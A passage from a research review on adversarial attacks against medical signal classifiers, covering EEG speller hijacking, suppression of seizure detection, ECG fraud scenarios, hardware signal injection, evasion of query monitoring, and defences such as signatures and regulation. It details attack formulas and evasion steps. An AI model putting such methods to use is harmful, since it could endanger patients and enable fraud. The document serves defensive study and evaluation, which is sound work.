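Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, attacked networks that turn brain waves into commands. They labelled a few hundred short EEG segments from people outside the victim model's training data by querying the victim, then trained a first substitute model on those labels. A substitute is most useful when its decision boundary matches the victim's, so they looked for new segments near that boundary.

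To make each new segment, the attackers picked two segments with opposite labels and ran a binary search between them on the substitute, which required no queries to the victim. They then moved sideways from the midpoint to keep the new segments from clustering, and queried the victim for the result's label. They retrained the substitute after each batch. In one comparison, 3,000 queries chosen this way worked about as well as 6,200 under an older method.

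The attack's success depended heavily on the substitute. One victim was EEGNet, a compact network widely used for EEG. On a two-class task, its accuracy fell from 74% to 41% when the substitute was a deeper convolutional network, but only to 73% when it was a shallow one. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design may therefore have to train several substitutes, though they could train all of them on the same answers from the victim.

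Jiang and colleagues report using 400 queries in this experiment, but that seems to count only the new segments. The victim model had also labelled the 400 starting segments, which brings the total to at least 800. Even so, 800 queries for any number of recordings is far fewer than 15,000 for one.

### Attacking through a public encoder

An attacker may not need even those 800 queries. Developers of EEG models, like those of the leading ECG models, now often adapt a large pretrained encoder, which turns a signal into a list of features, and put a small classifier on top. The finished model stays private, but if the encoder is public, an attacker can download it and calculate gradients through it.

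The encoder alone doesn't show which features separate, say, a seizure from normal activity. SW-ProxyCE fills this gap with 20 labelled examples per class. The attacker runs the examples through the encoder and averages the features of each class into a prototype p_c. A new signal's score for class c is the cosine similarity between its features z(x) and that prototype, and the scores go into the usual loss:

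s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c)

L(x, y) = −log(exp(s_y(x)) / Σ exp(s_c(x)))

The attacker then takes one FGSM step of a tenth of a standard deviation.

Features that vary a lot among examples of the same class would distort the similarities, so the method first rescales the features to even out that variation. Twenty examples are too few to estimate the variation well, so the method moves each estimate 40% of the way towards the average. For one encoder with a linear classifier on top, the victim lost 18.6 percentage points under the attack without rescaling, 9.8 with plain rescaling and 24.4 with rescaling based on the adjusted estimates.

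Cong and colleagues tested three general-purpose encoders on imagined movement, emotion and seizures, in 36 combinations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, fell by an average of 22.9 points. It fell by 31.8 points when the developer had trained only a linear classifier on top of the encoder, and by 14.0 when the developer had also retrained the encoder. Retraining makes the private model less like the public one, so the attack works less well.

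Many of these models were poor classifiers even before the attack. Some seizure detectors scored 54% to 59% on unaltered signals from new patients, where guessing would give 50%. Only four of the 36 models exceeded 80%, and their scores fell by 41, 22, 15 and 4 points. The 41-point drop was in a fragile emotion classifier, which fell from 86% to 45% under SW-ProxyCE, but also to 46% under an older attack that ignores the classes and to 71% under random noise of comparable size.

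The main tests also drew the 20 examples from the same dataset as the victim's training data, but from different recordings. A real attacker may have to use a different dataset. When the examples came from one person in another dataset, with 74 per class, the average drop on the imagined-movement task was 16.7 points, which is still substantial given that the attacker had no access to the private model.

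These experiments cover only EEG encoders. An equivalent ECG test would need one of the public pretrained models that Al-Masud and colleagues compared and a labelled dataset such as PTB-XL. The size of the effect could be quite different, partly because many ECG classifiers start with much higher accuracy.

### What rate limits and monitoring can stop

A limit on queries works only if it is strict. In 2019 Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, an attack with as many queries as Lam and colleagues' would take less than 18 minutes. With a limit of ten recordings per patient per day, the same attack would take more than eight years, but a 20-query attack would take only two days.

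Nemoto and colleagues suggest tying queries to a patient's identity and perhaps charging for them. They note, however, that an attacker can open several accounts and that strict limits or fees could shut out patients who need the service.

Looking for suspicious sequences of queries seems more promising for ECGs, because the attacks above repeatedly submit almost the same signal. HopSkipJump's test step is the current distance from the original divided by the number of values in the signal. At a distance of 27 from a 9,000-value original, the step is 0.003, tens of thousands of times smaller than the typical distance between two unrelated recordings. Even two genuine recordings of the same heart don't match value for value, so a service could treat near-copies as a warning with few false alarms.

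A step that small may be lost in the upload. If the recording has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, the typical change per value is about 0.006 microvolts, and a file format that stores whole microvolts would round it away. The attacker could take larger steps, but the estimate would be less accurate where the boundary curves.

An attacker can disguise the sequence, however. Blacklight, a defence for image classifiers, reduces each query to short fingerprints and raises an alarm when too many match. Liu and colleagues found that it caught older hard-label attacks in 95% to 100% of cases, usually within about a dozen queries. After they added randomness to their own attack's queries, it triggered no alarms and still fooled the network on about two in five images within 100 queries. They designed that change to evade Blacklight, so a defender who knew of it might be able to respond.

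Substitute training is harder to recognise by checking whether queries resemble each other, since it works best when they are spread out. Its weakness may be that some of the artificial segments don't look like brain activity. Jiang and colleagues didn't worry about this because the victim model labels any input, but a service could refuse to label such segments.

Query monitoring can't detect an attack like SW-ProxyCE while it is being prepared, because the victim receives only the finished signal. However, the attacker can't test the signal on the victim before submitting it. Across the 36 models, the attack overturned 60% of correct answers when the developer had trained only a linear classifier on top of the public encoder, and 28% when the developer had retrained the whole network. A fraudster with one recording to submit would therefore usually fail against a retrained model, and the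 service could count each further attempt as a query.

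## Do brain, pulse, muscle and glucose signals share the weakness?

Networks that classify brain signals are as vulnerable to attack as ECG networks. Small changes to an EEG have made a typing aid for paralysed people output letters of the attacker's choice, and have made seizure-detection programs miss seizures. There is much less evidence on pulse, muscle and glucose signals.

### What an attacker has to respect

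These are typical figures for each signal:

| Signal | Channels | Main frequencies | Appearance | Who sees the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 1 on handheld devices, 12 in hospitals | about 0.5–40 Hz for rhythm | about a millivolt, with clear repeating waves | often a doctor |
| EEG | about 8 to 64 | about 1–40 Hz | tens of microvolts, irregular | a neurologist in epilepsy care, usually nobody when it controls a device |
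| Optical pulse (photoplethysmogram, PPG) | usually 1 | about 0.5–10 Hz | smooth, but movement distorts it | seldom anyone |
| Muscle (surface electromyogram, EMG) | 1 to a dozen or so | about 20–450 Hz | much like random noise | seldom anyone |
| Continuous glucose | 1 | often one value every 5 minutes | a slow curve | the patient, several times a day |

An EEG is irregular to begin with, so a jagged perturbation should stand out less than it does on an ECG.

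Extra channels give the attacker more values to change, but the channels also have to agree with one another. Neurologists often read an EEG as 18 voltage differences between neighbouring electrodes. On each side of the head, two chains of four differences run from the same electrode on the forehead to the same electrode at the back, so both chains must add up to the same total. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, show that the 18 channels therefore contain only 16 independent signals. If an attacker changes all 18 separately, the totals will usually disagree, and no set of electrodes could have produced the recording. A defender could check whether the totals match, but an attacker who alters the electrode signals before the subtraction would pass that check.

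### The first attacks on EEG networks

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked three convolutional networks used in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain signals into commands. The three tasks were to detect whether a person had just seen the picture they were waiting for, whether they had just received feedback that the computer had made an error, and which of four movements they were imagining.

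The attack was a single FGSM step. FGSM normally needs the correct label, which an attacker may not know, so Zhang and Wu used the network's own output in its place. The change had about a tenth of the EEG's amplitude in the first two tasks and a twentieth in the third. These are the balanced accuracies of EEGNet, the most compact of the three networks, when it had trained on the same person's data:

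| Task | Guessing | Unaltered | Random noise of the same size | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awaited picture | 50% | 79% | 79% | 22% |
| Error feedback | 50% | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| Imagined movement | 25% | 67% | 66% | 16% |

The scores fall below chance because the attack pushes the network away from its original answer. On the picture task, EEGNet classified about 82% of single recordings correctly, so reversing every answer would reduce its accuracy to about 18%. The attack reduced it to about 19%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, as the linear explanation predicts.

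EEG systems that detect the brain's response to an awaited picture often average several responses to reduce noise, but this gave no protection against attack. Averaging ten responses raised EEGNet's accuracy from 78% to 96%. When Zhang and Wu attacked the averaged signal, accuracy fell to 4%, the same as if every answer had been reversed. Averaging shrinks the background activity, so a perturbation of fixed size becomes larger relative to it.

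They also attacked a network that first converts the EEG into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is over time. Its accuracy at classifying imagined movements fell from 74% to 20%. Converting the signal to an image, which Venton and colleagues had suggested as a protection for ECGs, did not protect this network because the attacker could calculate gradients through the conversion.

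The three networks were sensitive to different frequencies, which probably explains why attacks transferred unevenly between them. Perturbations for EEGNet concentrated between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds after the picture, while those for a shallow network spread over almost all times and frequencies. Perturbations built on a deeper network had a pattern similar to EEGNet's and cut EEGNet's balanced accuracy on the picture task to 30%. Those built on the shallow network cut it only to 65%.

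### Making a speller type a chosen letter

A brain-computer speller lets a person type without moving. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of speller that did not use deep networks.

The P300 speller shows a six-by-six grid of characters and flashes each row and column in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the user's letter flashes, the EEG contains a small positive wave, the P300. The speller picks the row and column with the strongest responses and types the character where they cross. At 15 flashes per row and column, one letter takes 31.5 seconds.

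To type a different letter, the attacker needs a perturbation that looks like a P300 to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues took every training recording without a P300 and calculated which small change would make the classifier more likely to detect one. They scaled each of these changes to the same length and added them up:

template ∝ −Σ ∇ₓL(f(x), "P300") / ‖∇ₓL(f(x), "P300")‖

(Their printed formula omits the minus sign. Without it, the template would make the classifier less likely to detect a P300.) They then removed frequencies outside 0.1–15 Hz and kept the first 350 milliseconds. The attacker adds this template whenever the row or column of the chosen letter flashes. The template is ready before the user starts typing, whereas Han and colleagues' attack can't be calculated until the complete ECG is available.

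In tests on two people, the speller typed the intended letter 91% of the time for one and 93% for the other when there was no attack. Under attack, it typed the attacker's letter 95% and 91% of the time, and the user's about 4% and 5%. The perturbation's amplitude was 5–9% of the EEG's during the altered stretches. With only five flashes per row and column, the attacker's success rate fell to 83% and 71%. More flashes make the speller more reliable but also give the attacker more chances to add the template.

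Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The attacker's letter appeared 55% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 3% (about chance) to 100% across patients. The abstract's claim that the attack can make spellers "spell anything the attacker wants" holds for only some patients.

In the other design, the SSVEP speller, each of 40 characters flickers at its own frequency, from 8 to 15.8 Hz. When the user looks at one, the EEG over the back of the head oscillates at the same frequency, and the speller picks the character whose frequency matches best. Zhang and colleagues built one adversarial template per character, with about a twentieth of the EEG's amplitude, and tested them on the eight people out of 35 for whom the speller worked best. The speller output the attacker's chosen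 character 80% of the time on average, practically always for three people but only 17% of the time for one.

That person's resistance came from the decoder, not from anything unusual in the brain signals. Zhang and colleagues applied the same templates, built for the old decoder, to an improved one, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the same person and 97% on average. The improved decoder was slightly more accurate on unaltered signals, so accuracy did not indicate how well a decoder would resist attack.

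Such a faint change is enough because the decoder compares how strongly the EEG oscillates at 40 frequencies, and the attacker can put nearly all the perturbation's energy into one of them. Even a sine wave at a randomly chosen flicker frequency lowered the decoder's accuracy for one person from 90% to 58%. Bian and colleagues later reached almost 100% success with a square wave at the frequency of the chosen character, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The square wave can start at any point in its cycle, so the attacker doesn't need precise timing.

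The P300 template stopped working if it started too long after the flash, and a template made from one patient's data almost never worked on another patient. SSVEP templates tolerated delays fairly well and usually transferred between people.

Zhang and colleagues argue from plots that the altered EEG is hard to tell from the original. The resemblance matters less than it does for an ECG, because a speller's user never looks at the trace and would instead notice the wrong letter on the screen. Most people would then stop using the speller, but a patient with no other way to communicate can't report the fault, and doctors might conclude that the patient is unable to communicate at all.

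### One perturbation for every recording

The speller templates are similar to universal perturbations, which work on many signals. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) extended the idea to neural networks by searching for a single perturbation that works well across a set of recordings. Wu and colleagues describe a smaller version that covers only some electrodes and a short stretch of time, and that an attacker can place anywhere in the recording. It generally still worked, but less well the smaller it was.

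*Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) trains a network to produce the perturbation, and reports that it beats earlier universal attacks and transfers better between classifiers. Cong and colleagues list a 2025 method by Zhong and colleagues that uses attention to guide the perturbation. A security review, *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), notes that an attacker could compute a universal perturbation once and add it continuously as the device records, without reading the signal.

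An attack should be easier to time on some EEG systems than on an ECG. In an EEG speller, the flashes determine when the important part of the signal begins, so anyone who can detect them knows when to add the template. Heartbeats have no such external cue, and in atrial fibrillation the next beat is hard to predict.

### Hiding a seizure

Epilepsy is a harder case for the attacker because neurologists do read the EEG. They sometimes also use brain maps, which are pictures of the head coloured by the strength of each frequency band. In *Perturbing BEAMs* (2023), Yu, Qiu and colleagues attacked networks that use these maps to tell seizures from normal activity. They cut 22 channels of EEG from 22 children into 7,016 five-second segments and trained networks that were right 92–94% of the time. Seizure segments overlapped by two seconds, so these accuracies may be too high if neighbouring segments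 were split between the training and test data.

Gradients can't pass through the software that draws the maps, so Yu and colleagues calculated a perturbation for the map, read off its value at each electrode, changed the strength of the EEG's frequency bands by that amount, and converted the result back into an ordinary trace. With a single gradient step, this changed 35% to 82% of the labels, depending on the network. Random noise changed 12% to 17%, although it distorted the maps somewhat more. On the network least affected by the single step, a stronger gradient attack changed 59% of the labels. An evolutionary search, which keeps the best of many candidate perturbations and recombines them, changed 80%.

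The same altered recordings fooled networks that take raw EEG as input at most 1% of the time. Modifying the attack raised that rate to as much as 64%. Reading the signal in two forms would therefore stop attackers unless they prepared for both.

Mohammadi and Zarei's tests are closer to hospital use. They ran four published or newly trained seizure detectors on continuous recordings from people whose data the detectors had not trained on. The main set covers 43 people and 128 hours. F1 here counts whole seizures, and the attack is one FGSM step that tries to suppress detections. Sizes are percentages of the signal's typical amplitude:

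| Detector | F1, unaltered | Change with 10% random noise | Change with 5% attack | Change with 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.56 | −0.51 |
| EEGNet | 0.57 | −0.02 | −0.53 | −0.57 |
| EventNet | 0.71 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

The comparison with noise is slightly unfair, because Mohammadi and Zarei added the noise to the raw recording, where the detectors' filters could remove some of it, but added the attack after the filters. Still, the gap is far too large for filtering alone to explain. Under the 5% attack, the share of seizures EEGNet detected fell from 58% to 2%. Running the attack in the other direction greatly increased false alarms, up to 34 times the usual number in another dataset.

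EEGWaveNet looks the most robust, but it was also the worst detector before the attack, so its performance had less room to fall. It also takes a majority vote among five networks, and a vote has no usable gradient, so Mohammadi and Zarei attacked the average of the five outputs instead. That attack may have been weaker than one from a more determined attacker.

When SeizureTransformer still detected seizures under attack, it did so a median of 71 seconds after they began, instead of 9. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency, so a minute's delay uses up a fifth of that time.

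Ordinary interference can do as much harm as an attack. Slow noise of up to 200 microvolts, imitating a badly attached electrode, cut SeizureTransformer's detection rate from 57% to 6%. The detector divides each channel by its standard deviation. If the EEG has a standard deviation of σₛ and the noise σₙ, this shrinks the EEG that reaches the network by the factor

g = 1 / √(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)

Noise twice as large as the EEG gives g = 0.45, so the EEG shrinks to less than half its size before a later filter removes most of the slow noise. This noise is many times larger than the attack, and a technician could see it on the trace. On a ward, though, seizures that the detector misses trigger no alarm, so the night seems uneventful.

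### Training EEG networks to resist

*Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) proposes a common set of tests for EEG networks, which should make results from different laboratories easier to compare. *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025) covers defences that use data alignment.

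People's signals differ so much, particularly in EEG, that a network trained on some people often works badly on others. Alignment addresses this by rescaling each person's recordings so that, on average, the channels vary together in the same way for everyone. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) combines alignment with adversarial training, aiming to improve both robustness and accuracy on unaltered signals. Achieving both would be valuable because making a network more robust often makes it less accurate. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, pursue both goals while keeping each user's recordings on their own device, and normalise each user's data separately.

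*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports that a new lightweight network stayed more accurate under gradient attacks than EEGNet and two other established networks on two datasets. Small size alone probably doesn't explain this, because in Mohammadi and Zarei's tests, attacks reduced the performance of an EEGNet with 1,649 parameters about as much as that of SeizureTransformer, which has 44 million.

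### Pulse, muscle and glucose signals

Wu and colleagues found that almost all attacks on physiological signals had targeted EEG or ECG, but their review covers the literature only up to about the end of 2021. It describes two relevant results without giving perturbation sizes or success rates.

Newaz and colleagues attacked a health-monitoring system that combined ten vital signs, including blood glucose, blood oxygen, EEG and ECG. All four classifiers they tested became much less accurate. Because the system used the signals together, the result doesn't show whether a model using only glucose would fail, or how large a change would make it fail.

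Karimian attacked systems that recognise people by their pulse, by transforming one person's PPG recording until it resembled another's. This impersonation is not clear evidence of the weakness seen in ECG networks, because a successful forgery might convince an expert too.

In their review, Wu and colleagues mention muscle signals only as a likely future target. They think these signals are complex and important enough to attract attackers, since the signals can control prosthetic limbs.

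### What is common and what is specific

Small changes to many values can add up in any long input. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of values. It is a factor of 95 for a 9,000-value ECG, and would be about 44 for 30 seconds of pulse at 64 values per second, 40 for a fifth of a second of muscle signal from eight electrodes at 1,000 values per second, and 17 for a day of glucose readings. An attacker should therefore need relatively larger changes to fool a glucose model. This is only a rough guide, because trained networks are far more sensitive to some values than to others.

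The signals differ more in what would reveal an attack. A smartwatch usually shows its wearer a heart rate rather than the raw pulse signal, so even square waves might go unnoticed. Someone with a prosthetic hand doesn't see the muscle signal either, but would notice at once if the hand opened instead of closing. Glucose is unusual because patients act on the reading itself. If an attacker changes a reading from 4.2 to 3.8 millimoles per litre, below the usual threshold for low blood sugar, a doctor who saw it would also call it low. The change therefore produces a false reading rather than an adversarial example, though it can be just as dangerous.

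## Could such an attack be carried out on a real patient or device?

Anyone who can change an ECG file before it reaches a classifier can use the attacks described so far, because the experiments also altered files. Interfering with a measurement while the patient is wearing the electrodes is much harder. Such attacks almost always worked in a simulation, but only 3 to 5 attempts out of 40 succeeded in a hardware test on a volunteer.

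### Who would alter a stored recording?

Chen and colleagues give two examples. A cardiologist could alter a patient's ECG so that an insurer's checking program confirms a disease the patient doesn't have, then bill for treating it. An intruder could intercept recordings on their way from a wearable patch or home monitor to an online diagnosis service, for profit or for fun. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, consider a wider group of people who might want to manipulate a diagnosis. Together, the two papers give this list:

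| Attacker | Possible gain | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | payment for unnecessary tests and treatment | recordings and recorders, perhaps details of the classifier |
| Patient | no bills for treatment, if an arrhythmia passes as normal | the recorder while wearing it |
| Recorder manufacturer | a share of a dishonest hospital's income | the hardware before sale |
| Insurer or pharmacy | lower payouts or higher sales | very little without an accomplice |
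| Intruder | money or amusement | files on their way to the service |

Billing fraud is a realistic motive for such an attack, and Chen and colleagues cite a cardiologist convicted of it. But both papers describe possible attackers and report no known attacks with adversarial ECGs.

A drug company might also have a motive to alter recordings. If a trial measured a drug's success by how many episodes of atrial fibrillation a classifier found, changing some of those labels to "normal" would make the drug look better. The altered recordings would have to come mostly from patients who had received the drug. In a blinded trial, the people who handle the recordings don't know which patients those are, so the attacker would need the treatment list as well as the files. This scenario is hypothetical, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Ono and colleagues examine it.

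An adversarial example is most useful to someone who controls the input but not the output. An intruder who has taken over the diagnosis service can simply change "atrial fibrillation" to "normal" in the report. A cardiologist who sends files to an insurer's program can't do that, and so has more reason to alter the recording. Even then, the attacker needs the model's parameters, a way to query it, or a closely related model to practise on.

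### Why not send in a different recording?

A fraudster could submit someone else's ECG instead of constructing an adversarial example. For instance, a patient with a handheld recorder could ask a healthy friend to hold it. Comparing the ECG with the patient's earlier recordings should expose the swap, but Chen and colleagues expect an adversarial example to pass this check because a subtle perturbation leaves the personal features of the heartbeat largely intact. They illustrate this with an example but report no test against an identification program.

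But identity checks can't work for a new patient with no earlier recordings, and they don't catch someone who reuses one of the patient's own recordings. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a patient may well have both normal and abnormal ECGs on file, and a fraudster could submit whichever one would get the claim paid. To catch this, the insurer would need to keep every recording it had received or verify when the device made each one.

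A fraudster may have a better reason to prefer an adversarial example, because it provides an excuse in an audit. Suppose a doctor bills for treating atrial fibrillation in a healthy patient, and a program decides whether the ECG supports the bill. If the doctor submitted another person's ECG, an expert who saw only that trace would agree with the bill, but a comparison with the patient's other recordings could expose the forgery. If the doctor submitted an adversarial example that fooled the program, an expert would see a normal rhythm and reject the bill, but the doctor could blame the software.

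### Adding a signal to a live measurement

An attacker who can't reach the file, or doesn't want to leave signs of tampering in it, could try to add a voltage while the recorder is running. In 2013, as Chen and colleagues note, Kune and colleagues used low-power electromagnetic waves to disturb the readings of cardiac devices, but didn't try to make a classifier output a chosen label.

Attacking a live recording is difficult because the attacker has to prepare the perturbation before the heartbeats happen. SAP and the stored-file version of *ECGadv* tailor the perturbation to a finished recording. A live perturbation has to work on heartbeats the attacker has never seen, which vary from person to person and from beat to beat. The attacker also doesn't know exactly when the recorder will start. At 300 values per second, an error of a tenth of a second shifts the perturbation by 30 values,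 about the width of a normal QRS complex. The recorder then filters out slow drift and mains hum, along with any part of the perturbation at the same frequencies. An attacker who has to stay near the patient is also more likely to be noticed the longer the attack lasts.

Chen and colleagues had no equipment for a physical test, so they imitated these obstacles on a computer. For a recording x and a perturbation p, their attack minimises

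E_t[D(t(x_adv), t(x))] + c · E_t[−log P(target class | t(x_adv))], where x_adv = x + h(p)

Here h is a filter that deletes frequencies below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz, t is a random shift in time, and E_t is the average over such shifts. As in their other attack, D measures how different the two traces look. The second term falls as the network gives the target class a higher probability. Because of the averaging, a perturbation that works fairly well at any moment beats one that works perfectly at a single moment and fails at the rest. (As printed, the formula shifts the ECG and the perturbation together, which would leave their relative timing unchanged. In the tests, Chen and colleagues shifted only the perturbation, which is the relevant case.)

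They also kept the average difference D above a lower limit. A larger change is more likely to work on other recordings and at other moments, though attackers normally want the smallest change possible.

Chen and colleagues built ten 30-second perturbations for each of the 12 combinations of true and target class, deriving each perturbation from a single recording. They filtered the perturbations and added them to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the same true class, at 200 random shifts. Success rates ranged from 97.45% to 100%, depending on the combination and the filter. Attacks that turned atrial fibrillation into "normal" worked more than 99.9% of the time. This is probably partly because a convolutional network applies the same learned filters along the whole recording, so a pattern that causes a misclassification in one place can often cause one in another.

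When Chen and colleagues shortened the perturbation in steps from 30 seconds to 5, the success rate fell considerably for most combinations of original and target class. It stayed almost level when the attack turned normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or noise into "other rhythm", perhaps because that class covers many different patterns. The rate also fell more slowly for attacks aimed at atrial fibrillation than for those aimed at "normal" or noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network labels a whole recording as atrial fibrillation if any part of it looks that way. If so, an attacker needs less time near the patient to fake the condition than to hide it, because hiding it requires making the entire recording look normal.

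These results provide little evidence about what a doctor would notice. The cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study read only ECGs from the stored-file attack. The live attack deliberately used larger changes, and the paper doesn't give the limits on their size. The simulated filters were also milder than those in many rhythm monitors, which remove frequencies below about 0.5 Hz and above about 40 Hz and so leave the attacker a narrower band.

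### From the computer to the electrodes

Ono and colleagues built the hardware for such an attack. They targeted a network that labels individual heartbeats after a filter has kept the frequencies from 0.5 to 50 Hz and a program has cut the trace into beats. Because the program may count a tall artificial pulse as an extra heartbeat, they limited the height of their pulses, which they call adversarial beats. They optimised the pulses over many heartbeats and random positions, much as Chen and colleagues had done. They designed one pulse to make any beat look like a premature beat from above the ventricles, and another to make it look like a premature beat from the ventricles themselves.

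On stored heartbeats, the pulses succeeded 65.4% and 56.2% of the time. They were large. The program rescales each beat to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the pulses were 0.19 and 0.40 high.

For the live test, Ono and colleagues attached electrodes to the chest of a healthy volunteer. A computer monitored the heartbeat for five seconds, then produced pulses in the same rhythm, and an audio mixer added them to the signal by wire before the target device digitised it. The team made ten two-minute recordings for each kind of pulse, with 40 pulses in each recording. On average, the pulses added about five false labels of the first kind and three of the second per recording. The success rates on stored heartbeats would have produced about 26 and 22.

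The attack therefore lost at least four-fifths of its successes when it moved to hardware. Ono and colleagues attribute the loss to electrical noise and imprecise timing. Their computer set the pulse length from the average gap between beats over five seconds, although the gaps vary. A pulse that landed on an R peak could also make the peak taller, and rescaling the beat to 0 to 1 would then shrink everything else in it.

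The false labels might not have mattered much, because even without an attack the classifier mislabelled about 7.8% of the volunteer's beats as premature. At 70 beats per minute, that is about 11 errors in two minutes, twice as many as the more successful pulse added. A clinic using this classifier would have to check such labels by hand.

The attack was also easier in the experiment because the attacker had a wired connection and full knowledge of the network. For this reason, Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most likely attackers, since they can handle the device and might have inside information about the classifier. They believe that someone with moderate skill in electronics could fit the equipment onto a small board and hide it in a recorder. But they expect that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious, and they didn't test whether specialists would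 still call the altered beats normal. The volunteer was healthy, so the experiment also didn't test whether the attack could hide a real arrhythmia, as a patient trying to avoid treatment would need it to.

The success rates of 97% and about 10% can't be compared to measure the effect of hardware, because Chen and colleagues altered a whole 30-second recording to change one label, while Ono and colleagues used short pulses to change the labels of single beats. The drop within Ono and colleagues' own experiment is a better estimate of how much real hardware lowers the success rate. I would not treat even that result as a limit on what is possible, since it comes from one volunteer and an improvised device, and an engineer with better timing could presumably do better.

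### Why a prepared perturbation has to be large

Later work suggests that perturbation size remains a problem for anyone preparing an attack in advance. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) searched for a single perturbation that would work on many people's twelve-lead ECGs. They write that a limit of 10 microvolts, which they attribute to Han and colleagues, is too tight because heartbeats differ so much between people. Their method allows changes of up to 100 microvolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and up to 200 in the other five chest leads.

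With these limits, the perturbation fooled the network it was built on 82% of the time, a residual network 58% of the time, and a network of a third design 31% of the time. On two other ECG datasets, the rates were 29% and 35%.

Jia and Liao's published measurements don't directly support the claim about 10 microvolts. When they varied the limit, they started at 20 microvolts, changed it only for the five chest leads, and left the other leads at 100 microvolts. Still, the live attacks are consistent with the general point, since Chen and colleagues enforced a minimum size and Ono and colleagues needed tall pulses.

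Changes this large can alter the correct diagnosis. In 90.2% of successful attacks, the network's new label was myocardial infarction (heart attack). The perturbation imitates a raised ST segment, a classic sign of a heart attack. Doctors commonly look for a rise of at least 100 microvolts in most leads and around 200 in the second and third chest leads, so the attack's limits are close to these thresholds. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the altered shapes consistent with real disease, and count this as a strength because the attack could deceive doctors as well as networks. But if a cardiologist would also read the altered trace as a heart attack, it is a forged ECG rather than an adversarial example.

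Jia and Liao tested their perturbation only on files and report no test with random timing. They also don't explain how one fixed perturbation could line up with the ST segments of people whose hearts beat at different moments, a problem that a live attacker would have to solve first.

### What a digital signature can stop

A hospital or insurer can protect a stored recording with a digital signature, without making the classifier more robust. The recorder computes the signature from the recording and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an attacker changes even one of the 9,000 values, the check fails. If the signature also covers the time and the device's serial number, the check can expose many reused or swapped recordings, but it would miss a friend's ECG taken on the patient's recorder.

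The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that devices authenticate both stored and transmitted information. It warns manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that detect accidental errors. An attacker who changes the recording can usually recalculate the code.

The guidance also notes that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity". A signature shows that nobody has changed the recording since the device signed it, but the recording may already have been wrong. Ono and colleagues' mixer added its pulses before the signal was digitised, so a recorder would have signed the altered heartbeats as genuine. Signatures therefore address file attacks, for which the experimental evidence is strong, but not live attacks, for which it is much weaker. The FDA also recommends tamper-evident seals on a device's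 case and sensitive ports. These could reveal a circuit hidden inside a recorder, but not one connected between the electrodes and the recorder.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's recommendations on device cybersecurity are not binding in themselves, but the guidance also explains legal duties that apply to makers of what US law calls cyber devices. In January 2025, the agency published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". The draft covers threats specific to AI, including data poisoning and model theft, according to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The security company Blue Goat Cyber also lists evasion, another name for attacks with adversarial examples, among the threats that manufacturers should now address.

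Blue Goat Cyber still described the guidance as a draft in late October 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, its second tier of planned guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI is among the agency's guidance topics for fiscal 2027.

FDA reviewers may already be asking about these threats. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft appeared. Some of the questions concern products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. Its examples are about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so they don't show how often the FDA asks for tests with adversarial examples.

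The robustness rule in the European Union's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify which attacks a system must withstand or how large a perturbation it should tolerate. It is also unclear how well "unauthorised third parties" fits a doctor who is allowed to use the recorder, although Ono and colleagues worry most about attacks by hospital staff.

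The rule doesn't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. An ECG classifier counts as high-risk by this route if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device needs an outside assessment. Systems on the market by that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

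Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would turn the rule into specific tests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Until those are published, manufacturers have to choose their own attacks for testing a classifier.

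## How does adversarial distillation training work, and does it hold?

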